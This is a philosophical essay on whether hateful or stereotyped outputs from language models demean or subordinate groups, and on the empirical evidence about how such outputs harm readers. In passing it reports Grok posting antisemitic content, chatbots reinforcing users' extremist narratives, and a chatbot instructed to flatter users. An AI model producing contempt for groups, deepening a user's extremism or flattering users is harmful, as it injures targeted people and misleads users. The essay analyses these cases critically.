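Meaning-based accounts are meant to explain how a contemptuous sentence could wrong a group even when nobody felt or endorsed the contempt. Deborah Hellman developed a leading version for discrimination law, where a similar puzzle arises because an official who enforces an insulting rule may have no particular feelings about the people it insults.

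### Hellman's two conditions

Hellman (2014) argues in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act, policy or practice demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of equal concern or respect, and if whoever is responsible for it has the power to put them down.

What an act expresses depends on its setting. When Montgomery, Alabama, made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus, the rule expressed that they were inferior. A school district that seats teenagers at the back and small children near the driver insults nobody, because teenagers have no history of being denied their rights and most of them like the back. Hellman thinks a judge finds the meaning of a practice by interpreting it within its culture, without needing to know what anyone intended or to measure what the practice did to its targets. In *Brown v. Board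 of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools, Chief Justice Warren cited psychological evidence that segregation made Black children feel inferior. A court needs such evidence only if the wrong lies in how the children felt rather than in what segregation expressed. Rosa Parks kept her self-respect when she refused to move to the back of the bus and may not have felt demeaned at all, but Hellman thinks the city still demeaned her.

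Hellman explains the power condition by comparing demeaning with giving orders. A boss who tells an employee to do something has given an order even if the employee ignores it, but an employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request, even if the boss complies. Similarly, a person without power can insult someone but can't demean them. Power here means what one party can do to the other, such as fire or jail her. Hellman uses this condition to explain why the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels to turn away Black travellers but exempts a homeowner who lets out a few rooms. Both refusals carry largely the same message, but the hotel owner delivers it "in a loud voice and with a larger stick".

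Hellman's account of demeaning plainly covers acts that someone chooses without meaning to insult anyone. She describes a parent who dances awkwardly in front of her teenager's friends and humiliates the child without meaning to. The account also applies fairly easily to a developer's choice to release a language model and a user's choice to type a prompt. It is less clear that it covers the output itself if the output surprises them both, because then nobody chose the words.

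The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* presents an objection that is especially awkward for machine-generated text. A tourist utters a slur abroad without knowing what it means. If he hurt no one and wasn't careless, it is hard to see what he did wrong. If he did hurt someone or was careless, the harm or his state of mind explains the wrong, and the word's public meaning seems to add nothing. A language model resembles the innocent tourist because it can't be blamed for failing to look the word up.

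One reply is that the meaning of an act is the attitude observers could reasonably attribute to the agent, whatever the agent feels. This works quite well for companies, since people routinely judge from a company's conduct whether it respects its customers. It works less well for the model, because readers who think models have no attitudes have no reason to attribute one to it. Another reply, from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, is that demeaning treatment deprives people of social recognition, which is the acknowledgment by others that their identity is valuable. But people more obviously need recognition from one another and from institutions than from software.

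### Stories about women

Yun and colleagues apply Hellman's account to language models and say that some skewed patterns are of little moral concern, such as a model writing about more cat lovers than dog lovers. Their main example of a demeaning pattern comes from Lucy and Bamman, who found that GPT-3's stories about women featured family, feelings and body parts more than its stories about men did. Lucy and Bamman also compared the descriptions of characters with lists of words for appearance, intellect and power, and found that appearance was associated more with women and power more with men. GPT-3 included more masculine characters overall, and it wrote more when the character in the prompt fitted a stereotype. Because the model is old, these results are more useful as an illustration of a demeaning pattern than as evidence about current models.

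Yun and colleagues think this pattern expresses that women have lower status. They rely on feminist work about objectification, which holds that identifying a woman mainly with her body fails to recognise her as an agent equal to a man. But Hellman herself worries that her first condition may be too demanding, because an act can disparage people without expressing that they have less moral worth. Hanoch Sheinman, one of her critics, gives the example of someone who believes in traditional gender roles, who can think that men and women are suited to different tasks and still think they matter equally. Many of GPT-3's stories about mothers and feelings may express nothing worse than that, though the emphasis on body parts is harder to excuse.

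Hellman responds to the worry by allowing a second kind of disrespect, which requires no symbolic message. A child who leaves dirty dishes all over the kitchen just before a parent must cook dinner shows disrespect by ignoring the parent's interests. Ordinary thoughtlessness like this isn't demeaning, but ignoring someone's interests can be demeaning when the stakes are as high as their ability to work or marry. A developer who knew that its model kept writing women as powerless, and didn't care, would show this second kind of disrespect. The stakes are probably closer to the dishes than to a job when the model writes a bedtime story, but they would be higher if a publisher used it to write schoolbooks.

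This case also differs from Hellman's examples. Her theory is about how people treat actual people, for example by seating them or refusing them a room. GPT-3 treated fictional characters differently, which took nothing from any real woman. The theory covers real women here only if representing a group as lesser is itself a way of treating its members as lesser. That is plausible for a racist poster in a public square. Yun and colleagues move quickly to this conclusion, saying that the association with less power and agency itself gives women a lower status.

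### Whether wide use amounts to power

To argue that language models meet the second condition, Yun and colleagues point to how widely people use them. They cite reports on ChatGPT's consequences for policing and higher education, and the use of models in debt collection, companionship and the military. They add that older algorithms for recruitment, face recognition and crime prediction have already done harm. They conclude from this that models are in a position of power.

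The examples don't support the conclusion equally well. If a lender's model writes harsher letters to members of one religion, the lender's power over its debtors backs each letter, which makes the case similar to that of Hellman's boss. A story generator has no comparable power over anyone, even if it is popular. Millions of people can read horoscopes without the horoscopes having any power over them in Hellman's sense.

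Hellman also says she doesn't measure power by adding up effects. If every homeowner in a region refused to rent rooms to Black travellers, the combined effect could be large, but each homeowner would still have little power. Yun and colleagues, by contrast, test for power by asking whether models can turn bias into "real harm". That is an odd test for a paper meant to show that biased models are wrong regardless of outcome.

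The best textual support for Yun and colleagues' claim that models have power may be that Hellman includes the ability to mock someone among her examples of power. A chatbot's output can mock people, but so can almost anyone. If mockery were enough, the power condition would exclude hardly anybody, not even the homeowner it was supposed to excuse. One could instead drop the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sophia Moreau in which a male student keeps a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. He seems to demean her even though neither has power over the other. If so, Yun and colleagues don't need to show that models have power, but they do need another way to distinguish demeaning from merely insulting.

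The power condition is easier to satisfy if we treat the developer as the actor. A large company whose product people depend on at work and at school is more like the hotel than the homeowner. But then the company does the demeaning by offering the product, so we have to judge the company's conduct rather than the output.

### Speech that ranks people

Feminist philosophers have a related theory that speech can subordinate people as well as cause others to do so. Holdier and Weirich trace it to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who considered objectification the primary process by which women are subjected, and to the philosopher Rae Langton, who analysed pornography using Austin's idea of an illocutionary act.

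Verdictives and exercitives are two kinds of illocutionary act. A verdictive gives a ruling that makes something so, as when a football referee calls a player offside. An exercitive changes what people are allowed to do, as when a parent sets a bedtime. Speech subordinates people when it ranks them as inferior and licenses others to mistreat them. On this view, a law barring members of a race from voting subordinates them as soon as it takes effect, even if none of them planned to vote.

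Acts of both kinds normally require authority. A fan who shouts "Offside!" from the stands hasn't made a ruling. A ten-year-old can tell her brother it's bedtime but can't set his bedtime. Legislatures have authority over voting, and hotel owners have some over who may stay, but a bigot shouting at a stranger on a train apparently has none. The philosopher Ishani Maitra calls this the Authority Problem.

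Maitra answers that authority is easier to get than it looks. Someone who has it can pass it on, sometimes just by failing to intervene. A speaker can also acquire it while speaking. If a group of friends can't get a camping trip organised and one of them starts assigning jobs, she gains the authority to do so once the others go along with her. Similarly, the bigot on the train may acquire authority when the other passengers let his remarks stand. But people stay silent for many reasons, and passengers who do so out of fear haven't given him authority.

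Mary Kate McGowan, a philosopher at Wellesley College, argues instead that speech can change norms without authority. *On Covert Exercitives* contrasts a chief executive's announcement that the company will approve no more overtime, which relies on authority, with the way remarks change the norms of any conversation. In Holdier and Weirich's example of the second kind, a guest at a holiday dinner needs no authority to say that the yams are burnt, but once someone has said it, the other guests can mention it without causing fresh offence. McGowan thinks the same thing happens in other activities governed by norms, so a racist remark can make racist treatment more acceptable in the place where someone makes it. *Beyond Speech Acts* (McGowan 2022) adds that these effects are often unintended and barely conscious, so a theory of deliberate speech acts will miss them.

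*Sometimes, It Is Just Words* (2021) objects that hearers can dismiss, ignore or overrule an ugly remark, so it proposes a norm but doesn't always enact one. The objection seems right about many conversations. A guest who insists that the yams are delicious can make it awkward to complain about them.

Of these theories, McGowan's is the easiest to extend to language models, because it holds that a speaker can lower a group's status without intending to and without any special standing. A chatbot's output does change what it makes sense to type next. But the norms of a conversation apply to the people in it, and most chats with a model include only one person, so what becomes acceptable there need not become acceptable elsewhere.

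### Chatbots as authorities

Chatbots hold no official position, but many people treat them as experts. According to the Prindle Institute's *Grok, Is This True?*, users of X ask Grok to check other people's claims so often that it has become a joke, and some people preface what they say with "ChatGPT says". But this trust is uneven. Another Prindle essay, *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, describes a survey in which ChatGPT users overwhelmingly distrusted the information it gave about the 2024 US election. The essay also suggests that people who suspect everyone else of trying to mislead them might trust a chatbot because it has no intentions.

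Expertise alone doesn't give a speaker the authority that subordinating speech needs. A referee's call makes a player offside for the purposes of the game, whereas a doctor's diagnosis is only a good reason to believe that a patient has measles. If everyone believed a chatbot's claim that some group was inferior, the output would have had a terrible effect by spreading false beliefs, but producing it would not itself have ranked the group as inferior. Expertise helps even less with licensing, because a person can know everything about a group and still have no right to permit its mistreatment.

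Social standing may be a partial exception, because it depends on what people accept. A magazine that everyone in fashion follows can make a coat unfashionable by calling it unfashionable. A chatbot whose classifications everyone adopted might affect a group's standing in much the same way. No chatbot has close to that much influence while people consult other sources and argue with its answers.

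Grok's antisemitic posts have a better claim to authority than most outputs. Elon Musk owned both X and xAI, and a few days before the posts, xAI had added a public instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A platform's owner decides what users may post, so a reader could reasonably have taken the posts as a sign of what X now allowed. Maitra describes this kind of authority, which is passed down from someone who has it. It makes the posts more like a notice in a hotel lobby than an insult from another guest. xAI later deleted the posts, which presumably withdrew any permission they gave.

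Silence is weaker evidence of a licence online than on a train, because most people who don't object to a post never saw it. Holdier and Weirich cite Alexander Brown's argument that it is less clear on the internet whether saying nothing amounts to assent.

### Companion apps

Holdier and Weirich argue that apps simulating a girlfriend rank real women as inferior, mainly because the user is safe from rejection ("relational invulnerability") and the apps aim to satisfy him as a customer. They match these two design features to signs of objectification listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, such as denying someone's autonomy or treating her as replaceable or as property.

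Holdier and Weirich accept the objection that software has no autonomy to deny, but say that the injustice is to women outside the app. Because the software plays the part of a woman, they argue, it communicates that the ideal woman has no agency. In their terms, it ranks women as "non-player characters", video game figures who exist only for the player's sake, and licenses users to treat their partners that way.

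A company can communicate through an app even if the model inside it means nothing by its words, just as a transport authority uses a red light to order drivers to stop. Arguing that an output can lower a group's status therefore doesn't require showing that a language model can speak.

The comparison with a traffic light also raises the question of authority again, since drivers have to obey the light only because the law requires it. Holdier and Weirich consider three possible sources of authority for the apps. An app might become popular enough to set standards for dating, and they mention XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that had more than 660 million users by 2020, though not all of them used it for romance. Large technology companies might lend such products their prestige. Or users might grant authority by going along with what an app communicates. For example, a man who moves one app's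 slider from "shy" to "flirty" acts as though setting a partner's personality were normal.

The third source is the most convincing because it describes something users already do, but a user who accepts the app's norms accepts them only for himself. The first two sources depend largely on what such apps may become. Holdier and Weirich say only that the apps would license subordination if they gained authority over romance. They also concede that the apps might not license anything if people generally treated them as games with aims unrelated to romance. So they make a good case that the apps present a demeaning picture of women, but their argument that the apps subordinate women is more conditional.

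Their argument applies to whole systems, not individual sentences. A good-morning message from a simulated girlfriend may be perfectly kind. Filtering out offensive messages wouldn't solve the problem, because they object to the settings menu and the guarantee against rejection. Their argument also doesn't show that a hateful sentence from a general-purpose chatbot subordinates anyone, since that chatbot's design need not convey any view of the group.

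The pattern in GPT-3's stories is also a feature of the system, but nobody designed it, and it is much harder to see than a menu. Lucy and Bamman found it by analysing many stories statistically, while an ordinary user might read two or three. It is strange to attribute a public meaning to something the public never encounters as a whole. But someone who read the model's stories for years might notice the pattern, just as readers notice how novelists of a certain period wrote about servants.

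### When the stereotype is accurate

Developers can also defend a stereotyped output by saying that it reflects reality. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive accuracy (how things are) from normative correctness (how they ought to be). A camera needs only descriptive accuracy, and one that blurred out anything immoral would be useless for identifying a robber. People are held to a different standard, and a man can't excuse a sexist remark by pointing out that it accurately reflects how his neighbours talk.

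Deery and Bailey's main example is language software that represents words as points in a mathematical space, placing words close together when people use them in similar ways. Researchers found that it could work out that man is to woman as king is to queen. It also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The second answer was objectionable because the software had captured people's use of language so well. This creates a dilemma, because correcting the software can make it less useful and hide evidence of sexism, while leaving it alone can spread the sexism further.

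The dilemma arises only if the software is accurate. The accuracy in question is about how people use words, since the meaning of "woman" has nothing to do with homemaking. A model may misrepresent even usage if marginalised people wrote too little of its training text. Yun and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian occupations in which models tended to treat jobs with equal numbers of men and women as male-dominated. Correcting that kind of mistake doesn't reduce accuracy. Yun and colleagues add that matching a model to the world as it is also involves a moral choice, because it assumes that reproducing the status quo is desirable.

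Hellman gives some reason to think an output could be harmless if it is accurate in every relevant way. Telling someone truthfully that she can't sing need not be disrespectful, because the speaker can still think her interests matter as much as anyone's. Likewise, a chatbot demeans nobody by reporting that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and the figure is useful to people who want to change it.

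An accurate statistic can lead to a demeaning assumption about a particular person. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu, who imagines a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator that someone is on the staff. Assuming on that basis that a guest is a waiter would be statistically reasonable but still wrong. Software can make the same kind of mistake. Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish sentence that used an ungendered pronoun and said John's brother was a nurse. The English version used "she", which may well match how most people talk about nurses but was wrong for John's brother.

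How much accuracy excuses a demeaning output depends on the task. Deery and Bailey discuss a line, often attributed to Aristotle, that compares the obedience of a proper wife to that of a slave. Speech-recognition software should transcribe the line faithfully, and a translation program should translate it. A chatbot should not answer a question about how wives ought to behave with it, but could reasonably report it if asked what Aristotle thought. Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to control bias in each application's outputs instead of trying to remove it from the underlying model.

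Accuracy matters little in most fiction. A historical novel has to get its period roughly right, but most stories don't depict a real scene. A model that keeps writing helpless heroines may be accurately imitating existing novels, but that is a poor reason to keep writing them.

### The heroine and the joke

A single story in which the heroine waits to be rescued probably isn't wrong on Hellman's account, because one helpless character is weak evidence of a message about women and the story generator has no power over its reader. To be wrong on Langton's approach, the story would have to rank women authoritatively, and nobody has asked the generator to judge how women compare with men.

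McGowan's account applies more easily here. The story presupposes that the heroine is helpless, and a user who asks for the next chapter accepts this, at least for the purposes of the plot. According to *Sometimes, It Is Just Words*, the user could just as well overrule it, for instance by asking that the heroine lead the army. A person would usually go along with that request, but GPT-3 might not have, since Lucy and Bamman found that words associated with power didn't fully cancel the stereotype. The user could reject the norm and still get it back in the next chapter. A newer model would probably follow the instruction better, but any model that keeps reverting to a stereotype gives its user less control over the conversation than McGowan's critics assume hearers have.

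A joke that demeans some group, requested by a man alone at home, is the opposite case. Its message may be unmistakable, but it lacks power, because the software only supplied what the man told it to. Hellman would probably call the joke an insult. Her account fits the developer's policy better, since a large company that decides to supply such jokes to anyone who asks has adopted a rule, as the hotel did.

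Maitra's idea of a licence doesn't help much either. The man's laughter might license the joke, but only on his own behalf. On McGowan's view, the joke could make further jokes like it acceptable in that chat, but the man had already done that by asking for one. If he has done something wrong, his own endorsement of contempt explains it better than anything the model did. The joke could still matter to other people if it made him more willing to repeat it at work, but that would be one of its effects.

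## What harm hateful outputs do, and the evidence for it

Seglow (2016), in *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect*, calls harm direct when the words themselves injure the target, and indirect when somebody else has to act before anyone suffers. A chatbot's output can directly hurt the person reading it. It can also indirectly harm people who never see it, as when a man repeats to his colleagues a demeaning joke that the chatbot wrote for him. Seglow thinks indirect harm is real but hard to establish. If one person airs hateful views and another later attacks a member of the targeted group, the attacker might have done so anyway, or both might have been responding to the same hostile climate.

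Jackson, in an essay on Middlebury's website, draws a related distinction between persuasive hate speech, such as pseudo-scientific writing about race and intelligence, and expressive hate speech, such as a slur that makes its target feel unwelcome. Most hateful speech probably does some of both. People who argue in public about which bathrooms transgender people may use are trying to persuade voters, but a transgender person who overhears them may conclude that she doesn't belong.

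### Injury to the person who reads it

Seglow argues that hate speech damages its targets' self-respect, by which he means a person's view of her own standing, held for reasons that other people could share. Some self-respect comes from agency, such as forming plans and carrying them out, and some from entitlements, such as a student's right to be at her university. Both kinds depend partly on other people. When classmates take a student's suggestions seriously, they confirm that she has something to contribute. Hate speech conveys that she has nothing worth saying and shouldn't be there.

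A student targeted by hate speech may still have support from her family, professors and coworkers. Seglow replies that this support doesn't cancel the injury, just as compensating a restaurant customer for food poisoning doesn't undo the poisoning. That seems right if she was injured, but some people shrug off insults, and a philosophical argument can't show how many do.

Even for human speech, the evidence of harm is weaker than one might expect. The legal scholars Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic assign "much of the blame" for minority groups' feelings of inferiority to the words children hear while growing up. Simpson (2019) checked the citations for this claim in *‘Won’t Somebody Please Think of the Children?’*. The claim rests largely on mid-twentieth-century books about prejudice, which treat racist language as one factor among several.

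An output can injure someone in the way Seglow describes only if she reads it, understands it and belongs to the group it attacks. Grok's antisemitic posts on X met these conditions for every Jewish user who saw them. An insult to a user's religion in reply to her request for a recipe would also meet them. The private joke meets them only if the man belongs to the group he is laughing at. The sentences that engineers generate to test a filter might meet them, because workers have to read and label the sentences, and some of those workers will belong to the groups attacked. A girl who keeps getting stories about helpless heroines could also come to think less of her own prospects, but this isn't the injury Seglow describes, because the stories don't attack her.

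Seglow also has human attackers in mind. He defines hate speech as speech intended to attack its targets, and part of the injury he describes is that people who ought to listen to the student refuse to. A chatbot can't exclude her from a discussion as a classmate could, and it will answer whatever she types next. If Seglow is right about the injury, hateful words might hurt her less when she knows a machine produced them.

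### Whether knowing that a machine wrote it helps

Pei, Wang and Chua (2025), in *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators*, compared how people react to abuse written by humans and by a language model. They collected sexist, racist and generally abusive messages from social media and had Llama 2, an old model from Meta, write similar ones. Then they showed 363 American adults one human message and one machine message without saying which was which. In the group that read generally abusive messages, 76% felt uncomfortable with the machine's message and 61% with the human's. This doesn't show that abuse is worse when it comes from a machine, because the model may have written nastier messages.

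The researchers then told participants that a model had written one of the messages and asked how they would feel about receiving it. The share who would feel uncomfortable fell from 75% to 64% for sexist messages, from 76% to 70% for abusive ones, and from 60% to 59% for racist ones. Only the change for sexist messages was statistically significant.

These figures mostly come from people the messages didn't target. Three quarters of the people who rated the sexist messages were men, and only one of the 99 people who rated the racist messages was Black. Participants only imagined the situation, and each rated the same message twice with no comparison group, so some of the drop may have come from having seen the message before. We can't infer from these ratings how a Black user feels when a chatbot insults her.

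In an experiment for a bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), 104 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, which behaved either politely or rudely. Half of them believed they were talking to another participant. Rudeness made people irritated and angry, and their reactions did not differ significantly depending on whether they thought a person or a bot was being rude. With only about 26 people in each condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Ludlage also instructed the model never to use slurs or hateful content, so the experiment did not test how people react to contempt for a group.

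Aytekin claims in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* that the brain and body register demeaning words in the same way whether a person or an algorithm produced them. The research cited for this is about whether moderation systems can infer a user's intent, so it gives the claim little support. Ludlage's result fits the claim, as do the ratings of racist messages in Pei and colleagues' study, but the ratings of sexist messages don't. So far, knowing that a machine produced the words seems to remove some of the discomfort in some cases, but most of it remains.

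There is better evidence that people judge discrimination less harshly when a machine is responsible. In *When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 337 people in Türkiye were each given one of three invented news reports, about AI systems discriminating against women, human experts doing so, or farming. They then rated how much the AI systems, the experts or the farming industry threatened women. On a seven-point scale, the AI systems averaged 4.52, the experts 5.56 and farming 3.26. The gap between the AI systems and the experts is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a study of this kind. A second experiment, with 342 Americans, also found that people considered discrimination by AI less threatening.

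*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of sexist hiring. They had more than 3,900 participants from the United States, Canada and Norway, according to *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022). People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. Outrage is a poor measure of injury, since a woman rejected by a biased algorithm loses the job however people react. The experiments also tested reactions to decisions and news reports, not to hateful text.

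### Changing what readers believe

Hateful text can also do harm by persuading people, or by making them think that mistreating a group is normal. This can happen even if no member of the group sees the text, as long as it reaches someone who will later hire, rent to or teach them, or vote on policies that affect them. This is the broadest of the possible routes to harm. In principle, this kind of harm could follow from the private joke, the novelist's bigot and the story generator, but it could follow from the filter test only if the sentences leak or influence the people labelling them.

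Fumagalli, in *Propositional attitudes, harm and public hate speech situations*, doubts that a single hateful speech changes anyone's attitudes in a traceable way. He gives the example of Attilio Fontana, an Italian politician who called on his audience to defend the white race. Fumagalli points out that such an appeal works only if speaker and listener already have some common ground about the group being targeted. A voter who applauds probably had the attitude beforehand, perhaps without realising it, and the speech will probably fail with a voter who didn't. Fumagalli therefore proposes a "maieutic" account, from the Greek word for midwifery, in which hateful speech brings out attitudes that people already hold. He sees nothing intrinsically harmful in an attitude becoming more visible.

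One of Fumagalli's reviewers objected that attitudes come in degrees, so a speech might strengthen one without creating it. Fumagalli answers that this amounts to bringing a weak attitude into clear consciousness. But that change could matter a good deal, and we can't tell how a person will act just from calling it maieutic. A landlord who becomes aware that he dislikes some group might start turning its members away, or he might be ashamed and start treating them fairly.

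Researchers can also show that a text changes attitudes without tracing the change in any particular person, using the kind of evidence doctors routinely accept about drugs. If they randomly choose who reads a hateful text, and the readers end up more prejudiced on average than those who didn't read it, the text made a difference, even if nobody can say which readers it affected.

Simpson is sceptical for another reason. He thinks it is nearly impossible to isolate what hate speech contributes to how adults become prejudiced, because it is very hard to find an adult who has heard it without also living in an unequal society. He imagines an adult who regularly hears hate speech and considers racial inequality natural. She has also spent her whole life in a society where white people hold most of the top positions, and she may have drawn her own conclusions from that.

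Simpson therefore suggests studying children. Suppose a four-year-old lives in an ethnically homogeneous community and knows nothing about some other group. Researchers expose her to hate speech about the group under controlled conditions and test her again weeks or months later. If she is now less upset when members of that group are mistreated than when other people are, the reason can't be that she has observed inequality, because she hasn't. Simpson is describing what good evidence would look like, and he doesn't claim that anyone has found this result.

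An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the experiment, because it would involve trying to teach a small child to despise people. Researchers could tell adults about an invented group instead, but that group would lack the history that gives real hate speech much of its force. A company deciding whether to block an output has an easier question than Simpson's, which is where prejudice originally comes from. The company only needs to know whether reading one more hateful text makes people more prejudiced than they would otherwise be. A randomised experiment on adults can test that, because people with every kind of background end up in both groups.

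There is very little experimental evidence on how hateful text from language models affects people, and the nearest experiments are mostly about other subjects. In one of the larger ones, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people looked at mock search results on contested health issues. Some saw an AI summary stressing benefits, some saw one stressing harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes, their intentions and their support for policies, especially among people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI. People may hold their views about ethnic groups more firmly than their views about health policy, so the effect may not carry over.

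Readers who know that a machine wrote something may discount it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that text labeled as AI-written is often less persuasive than the same text labeled as human-written. In one of those experiments, however, by Böhm and colleagues, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

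Labels did even less in a later experiment about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Each group saw either no label, a reminder that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about flattery, or that warning with a list of the harms flattery can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they meant to make up with the other person. Similarly, a bigot might know that a chatbot is flattering his prejudices and still be pleased to have them confirmed.

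Akay and colleagues measured attitudes towards feminists in Türkiye and towards both women and feminists in the United States, and found no general increase in prejudice. In both experiments, people who read about AI discrimination had about the same attitudes afterwards as people who read about something else. However, American men who read about human discrimination rated women lower than men in the control group did, at an average of 5.67 out of 7 compared with 6.37. The average for men who read about AI discrimination was 6.27. This result was exploratory and didn't appear in Türkiye, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

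Questionnaires like these can also miss part of an effect. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of automated replies to stereotypes, points out that people may hide their real attitudes to look good, or may not know about their automatic associations. Most psychologists therefore use indirect tests as well. If hateful text puts readers on their guard, a questionnaire given straight afterwards could make the text look harmless when it isn't.

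### The private joke

When a man asks for a demeaning joke at home and nobody else reads it, the joke can do harm only through what he later thinks and does. If Fumagalli is right, it is unlikely to give him a new attitude, because he wouldn't have asked for it without some sympathy for its message. He may also know similar jokes already. A harm-based account can still object that the joke might make him a little bolder at work, but that is a guess about one man.

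A long conversation with a chatbot is more worrying than a joke. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes research by ISD, an organisation that studies extremism, into how chatbots respond to hateful narratives. Some chatbots reinforced the user's worldview, while others changed the subject or refused. ISD calls the private exchange a "closed loop" because nobody else is there to show disapproval. As the chatbot answers the user's doubts, the grievance becomes easier to put into words.

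That is a plausible way for someone with vague resentments to end up with a settled ideology. Fumagalli's argument gives little reason to dismiss it, because common ground that was missing at the start of a conversation can build up over an hour. But the research describes only what the chatbots wrote. Measuring the effect on users would require following them afterwards and comparing them with similar people who had talked to a less agreeable chatbot.

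### The public assurance of equal standing

Jeremy Waldron begins his book on hate speech with a Muslim father walking with his two children in New Jersey. They turn a corner and see a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or speak to them. His daughter asks what it means, and he doesn't know what to say. Nobody has refused to serve the family yet, but in Waldron's view the sign has taken away their confidence that they can go into the next shop without wondering how the owner will treat them.

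Waldron uses the word "assurance" for people's confidence that strangers will treat them as equals. In a decent society, people have this assurance and can usually rely on it without thinking. Everyone benefits from it and helps to provide it, mostly by behaving normally. Hateful signs and leaflets undermine it by showing members of the targeted group that some of their neighbours don't accept them as equals. In a society full of such signs, minorities can't rely on the majority's commitment to justice.

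Assurance is public, so an output has to be public to damage it. Members of the group must see or hear about the output and know that other people can see it too. Grok's posts clearly qualify. A file of test sentences doesn't unless someone publishes it, and a novel usually doesn't, since most readers can tell a bigoted character from a notice to the public. The private joke doesn't qualify either, even if a million people separately ask for one. If everybody learned that a popular chatbot supplied such jokes on request, the company's known policy would damage assurance.

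Seglow objects that hate speech is only one of many things that affect a group's standing. Others include laws against discrimination, the mix of people in neighbourhoods and workplaces, friendships and marriages across groups, and how the media portray the group. He quotes an earlier article in which Simpson called Waldron's argument an "exercise in consequentialist speculation". A person could keep her standing in a country that allows hate speech if her fellow citizens overwhelmingly respect her and other laws protect her. This is a good objection to the claim that hate speech always destroys assurance, or that banning it is the key to equal standing. It doesn't show that the sign in New Jersey had no effect on the father who read it, since he was probably not thinking about these other influences at the time.

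Waldron's argument is harder to apply to machine-written text, which he didn't have to consider. Assurance is about what other citizens think, and a hateful sign is evidence of what at least one of them thinks. An output that no person wanted is much weaker evidence. If a chatbot malfunctions and insults Muslims, a Muslim user learns something about the chatbot and perhaps about its training text, but not that her neighbours are hostile.

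She has to know that it was a chatbot, though. Pei and colleagues also told participants that each message might come from either a person or a model, and asked them to guess. In each group, between 72% and 86% attributed the model's message to a human. Many said that it sounded too emotional or too biased for a machine. So unlabeled hateful outputs can damage assurance by making a society look more hateful than it is. People who learn of this might then dismiss real threats as the work of bots.

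It is hard to say how much machine-made hate circulates. In *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*, Guarino (2025) reported for ABC News on Samantha Ettus, an influencer who posts in support of Israel and Jewish people. She said bots had deluged her pages with antisemitic messages since the Hamas attack of October 2023. This is one target's experience, not a count. Bots can also repost what people wrote, so counting bots wouldn't show how much of the text came from a language model. Readers couldn't reliably pick out the machine-written messages either, if they are as bad at it as Pei and colleagues' participants.

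The arguments about self-respect and assurance, and the research behind them, deal only with human speech. Researchers could fairly easily test whether both arguments also hold for AI-generated speech. For example, they could show members of a minority a local discussion page with some hateful comments, vary whether the comments are labeled as AI-generated, and ask participants how confident they feel about dealing with strangers in that town.

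### Measuring the harm itself

AI researchers usually separate allocative harms, such as refusing someone a loan, from representational harms, which come from how a system portrays people. Chien and Danks (2024) found in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that nearly every definition of representational harm in the literature names a behaviour, such as stereotyping or using derogatory language, but leaves out its effects on people. Corvi and colleagues' later claim that harm occurs as soon as a system generates the output can be criticised for the same omission.

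Chien and Danks think this approach leaves it unclear whether the outputs cause inequality or only reflect it. The approach also condemns some outputs that may be useful. For example, a system that depicts people with less education as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly, which could help a government decide whom to support. If developers removed the association, lenders might make loans that people couldn't repay.

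One proposal is to look for harm in what people think and feel. Psychologists already have questionnaires for much of this, including the Talbieh Brief Distress Inventory for stress and the Social Phobia Inventory for the fear of being judged. In one example, a model gives informative but biased answers in a conversation about soccer. Nobody loses money or a job, but a young player might come away with a lower opinion of her own ability, which a four-question scale of perceived competence could detect.

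Measuring the psychological effects of hateful outputs would be an improvement on counting slurs, but it isn't easy. Few people want to fill in a questionnaire after every chat, and those who do may not be typical. Chien and Danks therefore expect companies to rely often on changes in behaviour as indirect evidence of psychological changes. They also acknowledge that a self-esteem scale doesn't measure the anxiety or depression that may follow a loss of self-esteem. They offer a plan for measurement, which the companies with the most conversations to study are in the best position to carry out.

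### Adding up small harms

Chien and Danks point out that an effect too small to matter for one person may matter for a group. If a chatbot makes each woman very slightly less likely to apply for engineering jobs, no individual has much to complain about, but there could be noticeably fewer women engineers. Language models have so many users that this kind of reasoning is tempting for almost any harm. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

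total expected harm = number of conversations × chance of a harmful output × average harm when one occurs

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a month. In one out of every 100,000, it insults a group that the user belongs to, and the insult causes half an hour of distress on average. These figures are invented, but they show how the sum works:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.5 hours = 5,000 hours of distress a month

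Averaged over a billion conversations, the expected harm is about a fiftieth of a second of distress per conversation. The total is worth worrying about because the distress falls on 10,000 people, each of whom has a bad half hour. If it were spread evenly across all the conversations, the total would be the same, but it would be odd to say that anyone had suffered.

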